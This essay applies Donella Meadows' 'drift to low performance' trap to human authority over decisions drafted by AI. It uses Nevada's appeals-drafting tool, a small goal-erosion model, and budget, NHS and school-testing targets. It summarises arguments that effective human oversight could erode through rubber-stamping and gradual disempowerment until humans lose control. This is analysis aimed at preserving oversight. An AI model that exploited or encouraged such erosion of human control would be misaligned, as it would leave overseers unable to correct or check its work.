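# Fixed and Best-Performance Standards as a Remedy for Eroding Human Authority over AI

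## The drift to low performance and Meadows' two remedies

Drift to low performance is a pattern in which people respond to disappointing results by lowering their expectations. The next disappointing result then looks acceptable, so they put less effort into correcting it, and results get worse again. Donella Meadows, an American environmental scientist trained in system dynamics at MIT, described the pattern and proposed either keeping the standard fixed regardless of results or basing it on the best results instead of the worst.

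Meadows' examples included jogging, car repair, dirty rivers, public schools and the federal budget. The pattern may also fit human authority over decisions that involve AI systems, though she did not apply it there. An office that lets software draft its rulings may expect a little less of its human reviewers each year because they did a little less the year before.

### The loop that lowers the goal

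In *Thinking in Systems*, Meadows (2009) distinguishes between the goal, which is the state someone wants, the actual state, and the perceived state, which is what that person believes the actual state to be. As long as the goal stays fixed, a shortfall tends to correct itself because the person notices the gap and acts to reduce it, much as a thermostat set at 18°C switches the heating on when the room gets cold. System dynamicists call this a balancing loop.

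People in the trap act on the perceived state, which Meadows thinks tends to be gloomier than the actual one because they dismiss their best results as flukes and remember the worst. Worse, they let the perceived state influence their goal. When things seem to be going badly, they lower the goal, see a smaller gap and do less about it, so the actual state falls and the perceived state falls after it. This reinforcing loop amplifies whatever change set it going, and it overwhelms the balancing loop that should have held performance up. Meadows gives examples of the excuses people make as this happens, such as "Well, that's about all you can expect."

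In Meadows' summary of the trap, a goal that moves with past performance is enough to start the slide. She adds a gloomy perception of that performance only after an "especially if", as something that makes the slide worse. A floating standard, which people adjust towards recent performance, can therefore erode even where everyone reads the results correctly.

Meadows argues that slowness also matters, because a sudden collapse would alarm people into action, whereas in a gradual decline they forget how good things used to be. She compares this to the story of a frog that sits still in slowly heated water, though she says she does not know whether the story is true.

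Another reason people lower the goal instead of fixing the problem is that lowering it closes the gap at once, while corrective action takes anywhere from minutes to years to show results. *Drifting Goals*, a Systems Thinker management article on the same trap, makes this point and adds that some goals deserve to change, which Meadows leaves out of her description of the trap. The people involved have a hard time telling a sensible revision from drift, since either can be presented as a needed correction.

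Meadows (1991) had already explained the idea to newspaper readers in a column of 29 August, using her own jogging as an example. She once aimed to run six miles, then four, then two, then none. This is the clearest of her cases because the target itself shrinks.

Meadows' car repair shop is a more complicated example. Its excellent mechanics worked fast at fair prices, word spread, and jobs piled up. The owners raised prices and hired more staff, but they had no time to look for the best mechanics or train the new ones properly, and the shop still grew more slowly than the queue. Customers ended up paying more for slower and poorer work. Then they left, so the overload ended without anyone having solved it. Nobody announced a lower standard. It fell as a result of rushed hiring, and most standards probably fall in a similar way, without an explicit decision to lower them.

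News of beach closures prompted the column. In the summer of 1990, American authorities closed ocean beaches or warned swimmers off them at least 1,400 times because of pollution, including 338 times in California, 228 in New Jersey and 218 in Connecticut. Maryland closed none because it had no practice of closing beaches. Someone had proposed a national standard for closures, which showed that the goal had moved from clean water to consistent warnings. Meadows objected that people who would once have been outraged by any sewage on a beach were now asking for a uniform warning about it.

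Meadows is a little unfair to the proposal. Maryland's figure of zero doesn't show how clean its water is, and without a common definition of pollution nobody could tell whether the beaches were getting better or worse. A goal is still necessary, but it is hard to hold steady without a uniform measure.

### Two ways to stop the slide

The column's first prescription is "Hold goals absolute." Meadows tells her readers not to base their expectations on current disappointments, and to keep up the tension between what they have and what they want, however painful that is. In her view, the gap moves people to act. A fixed standard is one that does not change when performance changes.

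Meadows' advice for reversing the drift is to "set your sights by your best performance, not your worst." The book explains that if people take their best results as the standard and treat the bad ones as temporary setbacks, the loop that was dragging the goal down starts to pull it up. A good result raises the goal, the higher goal opens a gap, and the gap prompts more effort. In these passages, the best result is the actor's own past best, but the standard can be widened to include the best that comparable people or organisations have achieved.

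Meadows prefers best-performance standards to fixed ones. The boxed summary in the book recommends keeping standards absolute, then adds, "Even better, let standards be enhanced by the best actual performances". The reason is that a fixed standard only stops poor results from lowering goals, while a best-performance standard also lets good results raise them.

Meadows reports no test of either remedy and no case in which someone tried both. Her evidence for the best-performance remedy is a joke, made in both the column and the book, that she would be running marathons by now if she had applied it to her jogging. Her ranking of the remedies is also inconsistent. When she returns to the trap in her last chapter, to complain that modern culture has lowered its moral expectations, she prescribes fixed standards and a fairer weighing of good news against bad, and drops the best-performance remedy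 without explaining why. She admits there that people can learn from systems thinking that they should hold a standard, but that they have to hold it themselves.

The Systems Thinker suggests basing standards on goals outside the system, such as a customer's requirements, because they are less exposed to the pressure that lowers standards. Its own example shows that outside goals can still come under pressure. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings law set deficit targets for the US government so that ordinary budget bargaining could not move them, but by July 1990 Senator Rudman himself was suggesting that the targets might change if a major deficit reduction came with the change.

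### Formal and effective authority

Applied to AI, the standard would protect human decision authority, which is the power of people to make, change or stop a decision that involves an AI system. It includes both formal authority, the right to decide as stated in a rule or job description, and effective authority, the ability to change the outcome in practice. Effective authority requires information, time, skill and power.

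The distinction is older than current AI. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior who has the right to decide and a subordinate who proposes projects. Finding out which project is best takes effort, and the superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. The superior picks the project she prefers if she is informed. Otherwise she approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends, because choosing blindly could be worse. So the superior's own judgement determines the choice with probability *E*, and the subordinate's with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

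Suppose the subordinate always knows the answer, so that *e* is 1. If *E*, the superior's chance of knowing it, falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the subordinate's share of the decisions rises from a tenth to nine tenths, even though the superior's right to overrule has not changed. Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the things that weaken the superior's control. They were writing about firms, and their subordinate has interests of his own, so applying the model to a drafting system is an inference. But the model's explanation of rubber-stamping carries over well. The superior approves the proposal because that is her best choice given how little she knows, not because she is lazy.

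An everyday case comes from Nevada, where the employment department, DETR, hired Google to build a tool for unemployment benefit appeals. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the tool compares a hearing's transcript with similar cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision. An appeals referee then verifies the findings. On paper the referees have lost no authority, and Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a government technology award, states that they "retain complete decision-making authority". It also claims that the tool has cut turnaround times by up to 75 per cent.

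That figure is unlikely to come from live cases. A later article, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, reported that the department was still testing the tool on old appeals and expected to launch it within weeks. Low accuracy had delayed the launch. The tool had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents, but the department's director said his staff had since fixed these faults. Officials expected the tool to draft a ruling in five minutes and a person to review it in ten to thirty. Without AI, the whole job takes ten minutes to several hours. The contract's target is for state workers to judge nine out of ten drafts correct.

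Whether the referee keeps effective authority depends on what happens in those ten to thirty minutes. At the contract's minimum, one draft in ten would be wrong by the state's own reckoning. A referee can catch the error if they ran the hearing, read the file and have time to write a different ruling, but one who has a full queue and reads only the draft does little more than sign it. State senator Skip Daly told The Nevada Independent he worried that "you get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it," which roughly describes a floating standard.

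Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a fuller list of what such a reviewer needs. She must be able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, know enough about the situation, have enough control over her attention and actions to follow through, and want to do the job she is there to do. They warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an office that ignores the reviewer's objections by default. They judge oversight by whether it reduces risk, which is narrower than authority, but a person who fails any of the first three conditions can hardly have effective authority either.

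Agreeing with the machine does not by itself show that a person has lost authority. A referee who checks a sound draft and signs it has decided the case. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real use of language models can disempower people, similarly treats deference as harmless in itself and disempowering only through its effects, such as leaving the user with a distorted picture of reality.

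### From one office to a whole society

The worry about AI and authority extends well beyond benefit offices. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. According to the paper, these systems serve people tolerably well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but mainly because the systems need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can give less weight to what they want. If AI systems came to do most of the work, every state might end up in that position.

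No one has to intend this. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to a rival that does not, and a government automates its administration because other governments are doing so. When people expect machines to take over a skill, fewer of them learn it. Kulveit and colleagues think these losses would reinforce one another, since companies that profit from automation can spend the money on changing laws and opinions. Elections and oversight boards might survive but have less and less effect. At the extreme, they think, humans could permanently lose influence and possibly go extinct. This argument rests on incentives and historical analogy rather than a measured trend, and they ask researchers to develop measures that could reveal one.

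Others dispute some or all of it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that formal authority could outlive effective influence, but denies that dependence must lead there, because people delegate decisions all the time and keep the means to change the objectives and the rules. It defines disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to restore their influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the mildest version, describing the process as local and often rational delegations that compound. The case for guarding standards requires only this version, in which some institutions could hand over authority in steps that each look reasonable.

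Competition and convenience, rather than Meadows' loop, explain why they would take the first step. So does a neighbouring trap in her book, "shifting the burden to the intervenor", in which a helper takes over a task and the original ability withers. Her example is children who could do sums in their heads before calculators became common. The drift explains why nobody raises the alarm. Kulveit and colleagues remark that many of the systems they discuss have no external reference point for measuring how well those systems serve people. Without one, the natural comparison is with recent practice, which is itself declining. Suppose that the share of faulty drafts that reviewers catch falls by a twentieth every year. The loss from one year to the next is always five per cent and easy to excuse, but after a decade the share is forty per cent lower than in the first year.

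Authority is in one respect a worse case than jogging. Meadows assumed that people think things are worse than they are. People probably make the opposite mistake about authority, because they can still see the signature, the job title and the appeal form but not the hurried reading. Observers would then overrate the control that people have and see no gap, even if they had never lowered their goal. A fixed standard doesn't correct that error. A state could require a referee's signature on every ruling for fifty years, and a signed draft that nobody had read would still meet the requirement.

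## How each remedy changes the course of the drift

Meadows described the drift in words, which leaves open how fast it runs and how much either remedy slows it. A small model can answer both questions. Let P be performance and G the goal, both starting at 100, and let t count periods, which could be months or years:

P(t+1) = P(t) + a[G(t) − P(t)] − d

G(t+1) = G(t) + c[P(t) − b − G(t)]

In the first equation, people close a fraction *a* of the gap between goal and performance each period, while performance loses *d* points because staff leave, skills fade or the caseload grows. In the second, the goal moves a fraction *c* of the way towards perceived performance, which is *b* points worse than actual performance. A fixed standard has *c* = 0. In the runs below, *a* is 0.5 and *d* is 2 unless stated otherwise. These are illustrative values, not estimates for any real organisation.

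### Three runs

With a fixed goal, performance drops to 98 in the first period. This opens a gap of 2, and people correct half of it in the next period. The decline slows until performance reaches 96, where the gap is 4 and the correction of 2 points exactly offsets the steady loss.

If the goal floats instead, with *c* = 0.2 and no pessimism, the first period is the same as with a fixed goal. The goal then starts to follow performance down, and the gap settles at about 2.86 instead of 4. Each period, people make up half of that gap, or 1.43 points, but lose 2, so performance falls by about 0.57 points per period without limit. If people also see performance as 2 points worse than it is (*b* = 2), it falls by about 0.86 points per period.

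| Performance after | Fixed goal | Floating goal | Floating goal with pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 periods | 96.1 | 95.1 | 94.1 |
| 10 periods | 96.0 | 92.2 | 89.8 |
| 20 periods | 96.0 | 86.5 | 81.2 |
| 50 periods | 96.0 | 69.4 | 55.5 |

After five periods the fixed and floating goals are only a point apart, which few managers would notice. The floating organisation is in decline, but it misses its own target by 2.86 points, while the stable one misses by 4. An inspector who compared them on this common measure would prefer the floating organisation.

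The long-run loss per period is *c*(*d* + *ab*)/(*a* + *c*). With no pessimism this is *cd*/(*a* + *c*), which is above zero whenever the goal follows performance at all and performance has some steady loss to make up. So, as Meadows held, pessimism worsens the drift but is not needed for it. Moving the goal more slowly only slows the loss, which is still about 0.08 points a period at *c* = 0.02. How fast real people move their goals is not well known. Theobald et al. (2025), in *How much do people revise their goals*, note that comparatively few studies have looked at changes in the level of a goal, as opposed to how people pursue a fixed goal.

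The pessimism result depends on the assumption that gloom lowers the goal but does not affect effort, which responds to the true gap in the equations. Meadows has people act on what they perceive, so someone who thinks things are worse than they are should also try harder. If *b* enters both equations, the two effects cancel and the long-run loss returns to 0.57, whatever the size of the bias. Her claim that gloom speeds up the slide therefore holds only if it discourages people more than it motivates them.

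The opposite error, overrating performance, is probably the more common one about authority, and it lowers performance even under a fixed goal. If people overrate performance by 4 points and correct only the gap they see, performance settles at 92 instead of 96, but they believe it is 96.

### Temporary overload

A single bad period can also start a slide, even without steady loss. If *d* and *b* are zero, nothing steadily wears performance down. When one bad period then takes 10 points off, performance under a fixed goal climbs back to 100. Under the floating goal it recovers only to about 97.1 and stays there, because the goal has meanwhile fallen to that level. Another shock of the same size takes off another 2.9 points. An equally good period would raise performance by as much, so in this version the standard moves up and down with events and falls over time only if bad shocks outweigh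 good ones.

Oliva and Sterman (2001), in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, found the same kind of permanent damage in a much more detailed model of a real workplace, a consumer lending centre at a major British bank. In their model, temporary increases in demand interact with the centre's rules for staffing, overtime and handling orders, and with its aspirations for quality, causing a lasting fall in the standard of service and a loss of revenue. This resembles Meadows' car repair shop, but Oliva and Sterman calibrated their model with archival data, interviews, observation and econometric estimates.

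Oliva and Sterman think services are especially prone to this drift because customers are present while the work is done, quality is hard to see, and the work takes a lot of labour. A bank that is short of staff cannot draw on a stock of finished loans, so its employees either work longer or spend less time on each customer. Reviewing drafted rulings is much the same kind of work.

*Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* has weaker evidence for erosion across the whole economy than for erosion at the bank, though the bank is a single site. The published abstract cites the American Customer Satisfaction Index for services, which stood at 69.4 in 2000, five points below its 1994 level. Another version of the abstract, on Oliva's university page, gives 67.7 for 1997. Satisfaction therefore rose between 1997 and 2000, which is hard to reconcile with entire industries being locked into a vicious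 cycle.

Bagodi and Mahanty (2021), in *Drifting the goals archetype*, compared holding a goal with lowering it more directly, by modelling a company case from the Indian two-wheeler industry. In their model, managers who took some other corrective action did better in the long run than managers who lowered the goal, even when current performance was disappointing. They advise managers to keep the long-term goal where it is. But the more successful managers also took corrective action, so their success cannot be credited to the fixed goal alone.

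### A fixed goal without the means to correct

A fixed goal keeps the shortfall visible but does nothing by itself to close it. If people can make up only a hundredth of the gap each period (*a* = 0.01), performance under a fixed goal falls to 21 after 50 periods, compared with 69 under a floating goal when they can make up half the gap (*a* = 0.5). A floating goal can therefore lead to better performance than a fixed one if people are more able to act on it.

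With correction this weak, performance also collapses under the floating goal, to about 4 after 50 periods. The main difference is how visible the decline is. Under the fixed goal, the gap grows to 79 points, which is too large to miss. Under the floating goal, it is less than 10, so an organisation that has lost nearly everything appears only slightly short of its goal.

The signal is useful only if someone with the power to spend money or change the work responds to it. A benefit appeals office could report every month how few faulty drafts its referees catch, and still have no money for more referees and no right to slow the queue. It would be using a fixed standard to document the loss of authority without being able to prevent it. In the model, such an office needs a higher *a*, which could mean more staff, more time or permission to stop using the tool.

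Even in the healthy run, the fixed goal of 100 held performance at 96, because people corrected only in response to a gap and so some gap had to remain. One solution is to set the goal at 104. Another is for people to learn how large the steady loss is and routinely make it up before they respond to the gap. Barlas and Yasarcan, two system dynamics researchers, include this second method in *A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations*, where staff estimate the loss from experience and add that amount to their effort. With a fixed goal and enough capacity, performance then reaches the goal.

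They also distinguish the goal that management announces from the implicit goal, which is the one staff pursue. Staff start by accepting the announced goal, but as they come to see what they usually achieve, the implicit goal drifts towards that level. If it reaches that level, the improvement programme fails, even though management never changed the announced goal. A rule that stays in force on paper is therefore not necessarily a fixed standard in Meadows' sense, because the people who apply it may have quietly adopted another.

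They do not have to believe in it completely, though. When Barlas and Yasarcan weighted the announced goal and past performance equally, the implicit goal eroded at first and then recovered, and performance eventually reached the announced level. The small model behaves similarly. If the floating goal moves toward the midpoint between 100 and current performance, the decline stops at 92 instead of continuing indefinitely. If the fixed standard has a weight of only a tenth, the decline stops at 60. Partial attachment to a fixed standard is enough to stop the decline, and stronger attachment stops it at a higher level.

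### Luck in the best result

Meadows' preferred remedy ties the goal to the best result so far. In the small model as it stands, this works the same as a fixed goal of 100, because performance starts at 100 and never exceeds it. The standard rises only when a result beats the previous best, which in practice often happens by chance.

Suppose that underlying performance stays at 96 and measured results vary independently around it in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, so that about two thirds fall between 93 and 99. The expected best of 10 results is about 100.6, and the expected best of 100 is about 103.5. A best-performance standard would therefore rise by nearly 3 points between the tenth result and the hundredth, even though the organisation had not improved. Similarly, if 100 equally good offices were measured once each, the top scorer would be expected to score about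 7.5 points above its true level. Offices with few cases have more scattered averages, so they are the most likely to rank first or last.

In the model, a rise through luck is not always bad. A higher goal leads to more effort, so raising it from 100 to 103.5 lifts underlying performance from 96 to 99.5. New records then become more likely, and if the goal always follows them, the goal and underlying performance both rise by roughly a tenth of a point per period for as long as the model runs. This is Meadows' upward loop, which requires only luck and willing people.

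It also needs people who can always do more. If staff can make up at most 2 points a period, performance stays at 96 while the record moves away from them. After 10 results, the next one has a 1 in 11 chance of setting a new record. After 100 the chance is 1 in 101, so nearly every result is a failure by the official standard. (Staff may also hold back on purpose so as not to raise next year's target, which is a separate problem.)

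One repair is to set the standard at the average of the best few results instead of the single best. The average of the best three out of ten is about 99.2, which is 1.4 points below the expected record. But the average of the best three out of a hundred is about 102.6, so the standard still climbs as the list grows. Averaging a fixed share of the results, such as the best tenth, works better. That average is about 100.6 after 10 results and 101.2 after 100, and it levels off just below 101.3 however long the list becomes. This standard is still demanding, at some 5 points above what the organisation typically achieves.

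A lower confidence bound requires stronger evidence. This method estimates performance over a run of results and sets the standard at a level that true performance very probably exceeds. For a block of ten results with the scatter used here, the one-sided 95 per cent bound is the block's average minus about 1.6 points. If 100 results form ten such blocks, the best block will average about 97.5 and its bound will be about 95.9, almost exactly the true level, so luck no longer inflates the standard.

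The bound needs to cover the whole block. Someone who took the best of 100 results, 103.5, and subtracted the margin for one result would get about 98.6, which is still too high because the calculation leaves out the other 99 attempts. The method also raises the standard slowly when people do good work. If performance really improved from 96 to 98, a typical block would support a standard of only 96.4. This caution seems right for a rule that carries penalties. For a target meant only to encourage people, the average of the best tenth is simpler and probably good enough.

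Another remedy is to base the standard on the best result of the last ten periods instead of the best ever. Without chance variation, this brings the drift back. Each period the oldest and best result is dropped, and performance falls by a third of a point per period. This is slower than the 0.57 of the ordinary floating goal, but the decline still never ends. Chance variation can hide the decline by producing new records, and a scatter of 3 points would roughly offset it. But a standard that holds only because the measurements are noisy is a poor safeguard, since it would fail if someone improved the measurements.

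### Goals that people give up on

In the small model, people respond as readily to a gap of 80 points as to a gap of 4, and they put more effort into closing the larger one. This is the model's least realistic feature, and it favours both remedies. In *Goal setting, evaluation, learning and revision*, Barlas and Yasarcan (2006) set out to include what happens when people fail persistently and become frustrated. They take this further in the longer model, which has announced and implicit goals.

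Performance in the longer model starts at 100 and could ideally reach 1,000. Staff have 200 days. They can add at most 15 points a day and lose up to 10, so full effort gains at least 5 a day. They continually compare the days they would need at full effort with the days left. Their motivation starts to drop once the days needed exceed about 70 per cent of the days left, and they have none when the days needed are about twice the days left. As they lose motivation, they can improve less, and they care less about the announced goal and more about their past performance. In the fullest version, staff also judge their prospects over the next 12 days and become discouraged if the goal looks distant on that timescale.

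Barlas and Yasarcan then ran this version with three fixed goals. At 600, the implicit goal eroded early, performance stagnated, and staff finally gave up. At 450, they lost heart, recovered between about day 50 and day 175, and gave up as the deadline approached. At 400, they reached the goal and stayed there. Staff had the capacity to reach both higher goals, since a gain of 500 points takes at most 100 days of full effort and they had twice that. They failed at 600 because they did not believe they could reach it.

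This is the best argument against fixing a high standard, and it applies with more force to a record inflated by luck, because luck puts such a record beyond what people normally achieve. Barlas and Yasarcan respond by letting managers move the goal. Managers in their model cannot observe morale, only performance and its trend. They project the trend up to 90 days ahead and set the goal at the projected level, but never above the ideal of 1,000 and never below current performance plus half a point for each day of the projection. Starting from an unrealistic goal of 900, they first lower it until staff begin to improve, then raise it as performance rises. Performance reached 500 in 200 days, 750 in 350 days and 1,000 in 500 days.

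An adjustable goal achieved more in 200 days than the fixed goal of 400, without the collapse that followed the fixed goals of 450 and 600. In the small model, a goal can safely follow performance if it aims far enough ahead, by at least the steady loss divided by the strength of correction. If the floating goal moves toward a level exactly 4 points above current performance, the correction offsets the steady loss and performance stops falling. At 6 points above, performance rises by about 0.29 points a period. Meadows' warning about goals that depend on past performance still holds when they aim at recent results or only slightly above them, which is how tired organisations usually set them.

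The evidence for the adjustable goal is entirely theoretical. Barlas and Yasarcan chose reasonable parameter values without fitting any to data, and they say an actual study would have to estimate them. The managers in their model are also unusually disciplined. They lower the goal only to restart improvement and raise it again as soon as they can, whereas a real manager with the same discretion could lower it and leave it there, giving a plausible explanation each time.

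Such a rule has a more basic problem when it is used to protect something people already have. Its lower limit is set some distance above current performance, so when performance drops, the limit drops too. In the small model, a goal that is always 4 points above current performance prevents gradual decline, but a single 10-point shock still permanently lowers performance by 2.9 points. That may be acceptable in a training programme, but it would be a poor way to guarantee that a person can overturn a machine's draft, because each crisis would permanently weaken the guarantee.

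In Barlas and Yasarcan's model, the staff start far below their goal and have to be persuaded that they can reach it. People who still exercise real authority over decisions already meet a fixed minimum set at their current level, so they have no reason to think it impossible. People risk giving up when their authority has already eroded and someone sets the standard at its former level, or when the standard comes from another office's best year.

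## Fixed standards in public policy

The model's equation keeps a fixed standard constant, but in government somebody has to refuse to change it, and that is often the same body whose results the standard measures. Governments set fixed targets for American budget deficits, waits in English emergency departments and American pupils' test scores, and eventually relaxed or abandoned each one. Laws that let officials tighten a standard but forbid them to weaken it have lasted better.

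A standard can also fail without anyone changing the number, and Meadows describes two ways this happens. The first is rule beating, which means meeting the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. After Vermont required a complex approval process for building lots of ten acres or less, it ended up with many lots slightly over ten acres. The second is seeking the wrong goal, where people obey the rule but the rule measures the wrong thing. India's early family planning programme counted the contraceptive devices that doctors implanted, and doctors implanted them in women who had not agreed. Meadows tells the two apart by asking whether people are doing something foolish because it is the rule or because it gets them around the rule. She notes that both can happen under one rule.

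### The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings deficit limits

In 1985 the US federal deficit was about 5 per cent of GDP, and Congress could not agree on what to cut. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act set a maximum deficit for each year, falling to zero in 1991, and left the choice of cuts for later. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) explains that the Act enforced these limits through a sequester, a presidential order that cut spending automatically if officials projected too large a deficit. Half the cuts had to come from defence and half from other programmes, though Social Security, Medicaid and many others were exempt.

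The table compares the limits with the deficits, in billions of dollars. The deficits come from the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Become Masters of Illusion When It Comes to Gramm-Rudman Law* (1989) and, for the last two years, from House testimony by Reischauer (1991), then director of the Congressional Budget Office.

| Fiscal year | Limit set in 1985 | Limit set in 1987 | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
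| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 161 (preliminary) |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 220 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 279 (estimate) |

Congress changed the limits in September 1987. It had a legal reason to reopen the act, because the Supreme Court had struck down the original enforcement procedure the year before, but it also gave itself two more years to balance the budget. The new limit for 1988 was $144 billion, just under that year's $150 billion deficit and about where a floating standard would have set it. The Systems Thinker warns that Senator Rudman's 1990 suggestion would bring the drift back, but the drift had already returned with the 1987 change. The targets were never really outside the system, because Congress could rewrite the ones it missed.

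Meanwhile, Congress found ways to comply on paper. The law applied the deficit limit to a projection made around the start of the fiscal year, so spending added after mid-October could not trigger cuts for that year. According to the Los Angeles Times, Congress agreed to spend up to $20 billion on rescuing failed savings and loan associations in the last weeks of fiscal 1989, too late to trigger cuts. It routed another $30 billion through a body outside the budget, and the accounting rules made this part of the rescue look like a $13 billion reduction in the 1990 deficit. The Pentagon also moved a payday from 1 October to 29 September, and the government paid farmers early, which together shifted $4 billion of spending into fiscal 1989.

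This was rule beating, because the only reason to present a bank rescue as a saving was to get around a limit. Senator Hollings, whose name is on the act, complained that Congress was using it as "a shield to hide behind".

The automatic cuts were no firmer than the deficit limits. Keith (2004), in *Budget Sequesters*, lists three cuts made under those limits. The first saved $11.7 billion as planned. A budget agreement replaced the second, worth $20 billion, after two months, and a later law reduced the third from $16.1 billion to about $4.6 billion. Keith calls the limits ineffective on the whole because deficits in those three years exceeded them by about $60 billion on average. The overshoots were, in order, about $49 billion, $11 billion and $120 billion.

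Some of that was beyond Congress's control. *The Budget Deficit* (1990), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, records that the forecast deficit for 1991 rose from $100.5 billion in January 1990 to over $230 billion a few months later, partly because of the savings and loan rescue. The sequester due that autumn would have cut defence programmes by 34.7 per cent and other non-exempt programmes by 31.6 per cent. President Bush and congressional leaders agreed on a five-year deficit reduction plan instead.

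Reischauer thought deficits would have been even higher without these laws. The threat of huge cuts had helped keep negotiators talking from May to September 1990, and they agreed on nearly $500 billion in savings. He may be right, but nobody can observe the budgets Congress would have passed otherwise. He also told the House that when targets become too tough to meet, "the targets get raised".

The replacement law, the Budget Enforcement Act of 1990, was better designed. It capped the spending that Congress votes on each year and required new laws on taxes and benefits, taken together, not to add to the deficit. Congress was now answerable only for its own decisions and no longer for recessions and bank failures. The caps also covered several years at once, so moving payments from one year to the next no longer helped, as Reischauer noted. Keith records no sequester after fiscal 1991, although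 Congress sometimes labelled spending as an emergency or passed special legislation to avoid one. The budget went into surplus in 1998, and the rules weakened once there was no deficit to justify them. In December 2002 Congress set the remaining balances to zero, which cancelled the cuts that were due.

### The four-hour target in English emergency departments

In 2000 the British government promised that by the end of 2004 nobody would spend more than four hours in an English accident and emergency department (A&E) before staff admitted, transferred or discharged them. Ministers then set the target at 98 per cent of patients, to allow for those who needed longer for medical reasons, and a new government lowered it to 95 per cent in 2010.

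The target worked at first. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, found dramatic improvements in waiting times between 2003 and 2006 and no evidence of the harmful side effects that critics had predicted. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, did find gaming. They describe hospitals that brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring their performance, and patients who waited in ambulances outside because the four hours started only when they went inside.

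The best evidence on whether the target did more good than harm is *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, in which the economists Gruber, Hoe and Stoye studied the spike in patients leaving just before four hours. They compared it with the smooth pattern they would expect without a target, and estimated that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital, some presumably just to meet the target. Yet deaths fell by 14 per cent, and the evidence suggested that this was because of the shorter waits rather than the extra admissions. A target can therefore do more good than harm even when it distorts medical decisions.

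The four-hour standard could not make up for a lack of capacity, though. Hospitals have not met the 95 per cent standard since 2015, according to a news summary from the charity Patient Safety Learning. It remains in the NHS Constitution, which sets out what patients can expect, but hospitals now work to lower annual targets. NHS England, which runs the service, asked for 76 per cent in March 2024 and 78 per cent in March 2025, and hospitals missed both. The target for March 2026 was again 78 per cent, and hospitals reached 77.1 per cent, the best result since July 2021, according to NHS England's *March was busiest month ever for A&Es amid meningitis outbreak*. With 2.43 million attendances, about 556,000 people waited more than four hours, compared with the roughly 122,000 that the 95 per cent standard would have allowed.

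The target for 2026/27 is 82 per cent. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *NHSE's three-year healthcare plan 'offers no meaningful roadmap' to tackle long waits* (2025) gives the three-year plan's ambition as at least 85 per cent, still far short of 95. By contrast, The King's Fund, a health policy charity, notes that the same guidance sets a goal of restoring the constitutional standard for planned treatment by 2028/29.

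The NHS's A&E targets look like a case of drift to low performance, with a constitutional standard that nobody enforces and a working target set near recent results. But the working target has now started to rise, much like the adjustable goal in Barlas and Yasarcan's model, which managers lower at first and then raise. Improving by 4.9 points in a year is a lot to ask, and the approach depends on managers continuing to raise the target after they miss it. HSJ's *A&E target set to be raised, despite NHS missing lower bar* reported that most hospitals were already failing to meet the lower target.

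The target also doesn't measure how long patients wait beyond four hours, so a manager who cares only about the percentage has reason to move a patient who has waited three and a half hours before one who has waited five. The Independent's *What the latest NHS hospital figures for England show* reports that in January 2026, 72.5 per cent of patients were in and out within four hours, while a record 71,517 people waited more than 12 hours for a bed after staff had decided to admit them. Twelve-hour waits had by then risen every year since 2013, according to The Independent's *NHS waiting list falls to lowest level in almost three years*. These figures show that the percentage can miss the patients who are worst off, which is Meadows' wrong-goal trap. They don't prove that the four-hour rule caused the long waits, because a shortage of beds would raise them under any target. The same target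 also led to rule beating, when patients were held in ambulances.

Results also vary widely between hospitals. In October 2025 the national figure was 74.1 per cent, but The Independent's *NHS hospital performance in England* gives a range from 29.0 per cent at Kingston Hospital to 96.7 per cent at Moorfields. Moorfields treats only eyes, so it is hardly a fair benchmark for Kingston. Anyone basing a standard on the best performers has to account for such differences.

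### Full proficiency by 2014

The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, required American states to bring every pupil to proficiency in reading and mathematics by the end of the 2013–14 school year. States had to set rising annual targets, and schools that took federal money for poor pupils faced penalties if they kept missing them. The act fixed the required pass rate at 100 per cent, but each state chose its own test and pass mark.

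Pass marks on different tests are hard to compare. In *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales*, Bandeira de Mello, Blankenship and McLaughlin (2009) compared states' pass marks using the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test taken by a sample of pupils in every state. For schools where pupils had sat both the state test and NAEP, they found the NAEP score that matched the state's pass rate. If 80 per cent of pupils in those schools passed the state test, the state's pass mark was equivalent to the NAEP score that 80 per cent of them reached.

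The pass marks varied widely. In 2007, most states set their pass mark for proficiency in fourth-grade reading below NAEP's lowest achievement level, "Basic". Between 2005 and 2007, 15 states lowered at least one of their pass marks, and fewer raised one. In Mississippi, an extreme case, 89 per cent of fourth-graders were proficient readers by the state's test in 2005, but only 18 per cent were by NAEP's. That comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because NAEP's "Proficient" is a demanding level that many pupils working at their grade would not reach. Lowering a pass mark is harder to justify, because it allowed a state to report progress towards 100 per cent proficiency even if its pupils had learned no more than before.

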